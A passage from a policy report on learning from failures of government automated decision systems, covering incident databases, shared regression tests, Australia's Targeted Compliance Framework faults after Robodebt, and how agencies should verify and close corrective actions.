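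Much of the registry describes possible harms. Only five of the 285 records that came from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations involved actual harm. A test suite that copied the registry's proportions would lean heavily towards what security researchers like to look for. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a software company, make clear that the registry also can't be used to work out how often agents fail or whether a safeguard works. It excludes conventional models that decide eligibility, so the benefits model's failure would not be included. Agencies that use such models will have to write most of their tests from their own incidents and each other's.

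### How lessons reach other agencies

The best-known public collections are poor sources for those incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection, draw mainly on news and trade media. The OECD's incident monitor also tracks media reports. Journalists miss some failures, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists this reporting bias among the limits of research based on such collections. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses. The AI Incident Database offers several ways of classifying incidents, but nobody has applied any of them to all of its records.

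McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, counted 6,173 reports by May 2026, but a rising count may only mean that people are using AI more. McGregor's example is self-driving cars, which can become safer per mile and still have more incidents because more of them are on the road. An agency that reports an incident should therefore include how many decisions the system made in the same period.

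A newspaper might report the invented fault as a computer error that left casual workers without benefits. Staff at another agency would not learn from that report which product was responsible or that an empty month triggered the fault. A one-page notice naming the product and version, describing the trigger and the effect, and attaching the regression test would be far more useful. The test uses invented people, so it raises no privacy problem, and another agency could run it in an afternoon.

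Vendors and lawyers may resist such notices because they fear lawsuits, so the contract should give the agency the right to share test results. Agencies that already exchange templates through the GovAI Coalition could exchange tests through it too.

It also helps to search old incidents before treating a new one as unique. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explores software that links new reports to similar incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database's term for a repeat with similar causes and harms is "variant". An agency could do much of this with a simple search of its own log, if staff record causes in consistent terms.

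### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework after Robodebt

The Targeted Compliance Framework, another Australian welfare system, can help show whether lessons from an incident last. It began in July 2018, while Robodebt was still running, and penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss required tasks, such as appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the largely automated computer system, and Services Australia delivers the payments. People who collect five demerit points in six months can enter a "penalty zone", where they lose one week's payment for a first failure and two weeks' for a second. A third failure ends the payment, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

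The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets out a series of faults.

| Fault | People affected | Discovered | Repaired or paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two errors kept people in the penalty zone too long | 1,165 | The first in April 2020 | August and September 2023 |
| The system cancelled payments without an official deciding whether to | 964 | September 2023 | July 2024 |
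| The repair of the first two errors kept people in the penalty zone after staff removed a demerit | 73 | February 2024 | April 2024 |
| People entered the penalty zone before officials had assessed whether they could meet the requirements | 88 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
| The system cancelled payments two days early | Still under investigation in November 2024 | September 2024 | September 2024 |

The 73 people were harmed by the kind of mistake that regression tests are meant to catch. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a review that DEWR commissioned, attributed the mistake to tangled code and to how the department followed its own regression testing procedures. Programmers had added thousands of lines of duplicated and conflicting code, and the department had no full record of how the parts of the system fitted together. A stored test case in which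 staff remove a demerit and the person leaves the penalty zone might have prevented 99 wrong penalties.

Regression tests would not have caught the 964 unlawful cancellations. Until April 2022, the law required officials to cut or cancel a person's payment if they kept failing to meet its requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate. The software kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse. A test written in 2021 would have had cancellation as its correct result, so the system would have kept passing. Staff should therefore record the legal rule behind each stored test's expected result, so they can find the tests to rewrite when the rule changes.

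People in the department each assumed that someone else had checked. The policy team thought the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood the amendment. According to the Ombudsman, quality checks focused on the content of decisions and not on whether the computer system followed the law. Deloitte found that in two of the three incidents it examined, the code was doing what its designers had specified in 2018, so these were not software bugs.

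Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, two months after the Robodebt royal commission reported. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July, without a public announcement. The department acted within ten months, much faster than in Robodebt, and without a court forcing it to. But as with Robodebt, the system kept running while legal advice was still in draft, which left recipients at risk of having their payments stopped.

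Agencies also need to monitor whether a pause is working. On 24 September 2024, DEWR halted a second kind of cancellation, for people who had not reconnected with employment services within four weeks. By the end of the year, another 45 people had lost their payments anyway. The department attributed this to errors in its internal processes and introduced daily manual checks. Since no cancellations should happen during a pause, even one should trigger an alarm.

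DEWR extended the pauses in March and July 2025 until they covered every payment reduction and cancellation under the framework. Deloitte's review concluded that it could not give assurance about the system's decisions. DEWR has since replaced the final report twice with corrected versions, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), and Deloitte has acknowledged incorrect footnotes and references. However, the Ombudsman reached similar conclusions in a separate investigation.

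The Ombudsman's first report made seven recommendations, including that DEWR not resume the cancellations, which had been unlawful, until it had corrected the errors and could ensure that decisions complied with the law. In December, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the department's approach to compensation was not fair or reasonable, partly because people had to find old records to claim more. By then 604 people had received about A$873,000, an average of roughly A$1,450 each. First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments the system had unlawfully cancelled, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. The report also recommended telling the contractors who issue demerits when officials overturn their decisions, so that they could learn from their mistakes.

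DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it. In its October 2025 *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*, it limited computer changes to essential ones and promised to test each thoroughly beforehand. In December the government funded human decision-makers, who are to consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before cutting anyone's payment (DEWR, *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025). Garbutt-Young reported in *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* that the system later went offline for a major upgrade that would take several months.

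In August 2026, the department's head, Simon Duggan, set out a staged return of its compliance powers in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. Each step depended on testing and on decisions that comply with the law. Two powers resumed on 26 October: cancelling payments when people do not reconnect within four weeks, and suspending payments when they refuse suitable work. DEWR expects the rest to return in early 2027.

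Welfare groups on DEWR's reference group objected. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, says that important questions remain unanswered and that the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in one year before the pause. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reports that advocates complain the government has not shown how it dealt with the unlawful decisions. DEWR has argued that many people who lose payments this way suffer no harm, because a large majority of those who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later. That may be true of most of them, but someone who finds work in the third month still has to buy food without the payment for the first two.

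At 80,000 cancellations a year, 300 test cases without a failure would be consistent with as many as 800 wrongful cancellations a year, and 3,000 with as many as 80. DEWR gave no test results in its August statement or on its October web page, so readers of those can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. Publishing the number of test cases and failures would show whether much of the criticism is justified.

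The 2022 law also required the department's head to create a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters such as fairness, bias and privacy, but the framework is still not in place. DEWR drafted one, then delayed it after the Robodebt commission reported, so that it would match a government-wide policy on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have adopted the rules and revised them later. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026, more than four years after the law took effect.

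### Who may close a corrective action

Delays in corrective actions are easier to spot if the agency keeps one list of the actions, each with an owner, a due date and the evidence that will count as completion. Staff should agree on that evidence at the start, because nearly any action can look finished to the people who carried it out.

| Action | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Add a regression test | Someone has written it | The faulty version fails it, and records show that staff ran it before the latest release |
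| Add a monitor | The dashboard is live | An artificial fault set off the alarm and the right person responded |
| Train caseworkers to ask about empty months | Everyone attended | Caseworkers had asked in 50 randomly chosen files |
| Revise the impact assessment | A new document exists | The responsible official reconsidered the risk and recorded a decision |

In the August statement, Duggan listed mandatory annual training on decision-making as part of the department's progress on the Ombudsman's recommendations. The training covers discretion, which was missing from the unlawful cancellations. Attendance doesn't show whether officials now use their discretion, but the department could find that out by checking a random sample of files.

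The vendor or team that did the work should not be allowed to close the action. The head of appeals or an internal auditor could close an action that came from an internal finding. If it came from an ombudsman's or inspector general's recommendation, the agency should ask that body whether the evidence is enough to close it. DEWR told the Ombudsman that many of the protections in its unfinished framework already existed. That claim might have been enough if the department could have closed the item itself, but the Ombudsman thought properly developed safeguards could have reduced the risk of the unlawful cancellations.

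If an action is overdue, the head of the agency should have to approve a new date and give a reason, so that nobody can quietly extend the deadline. Someone should also recheck closed actions after about six months. For example, the AI category that the US Department of Veterans Affairs plans to add to its patient safety reports will have achieved little if no clinician has used it by then.
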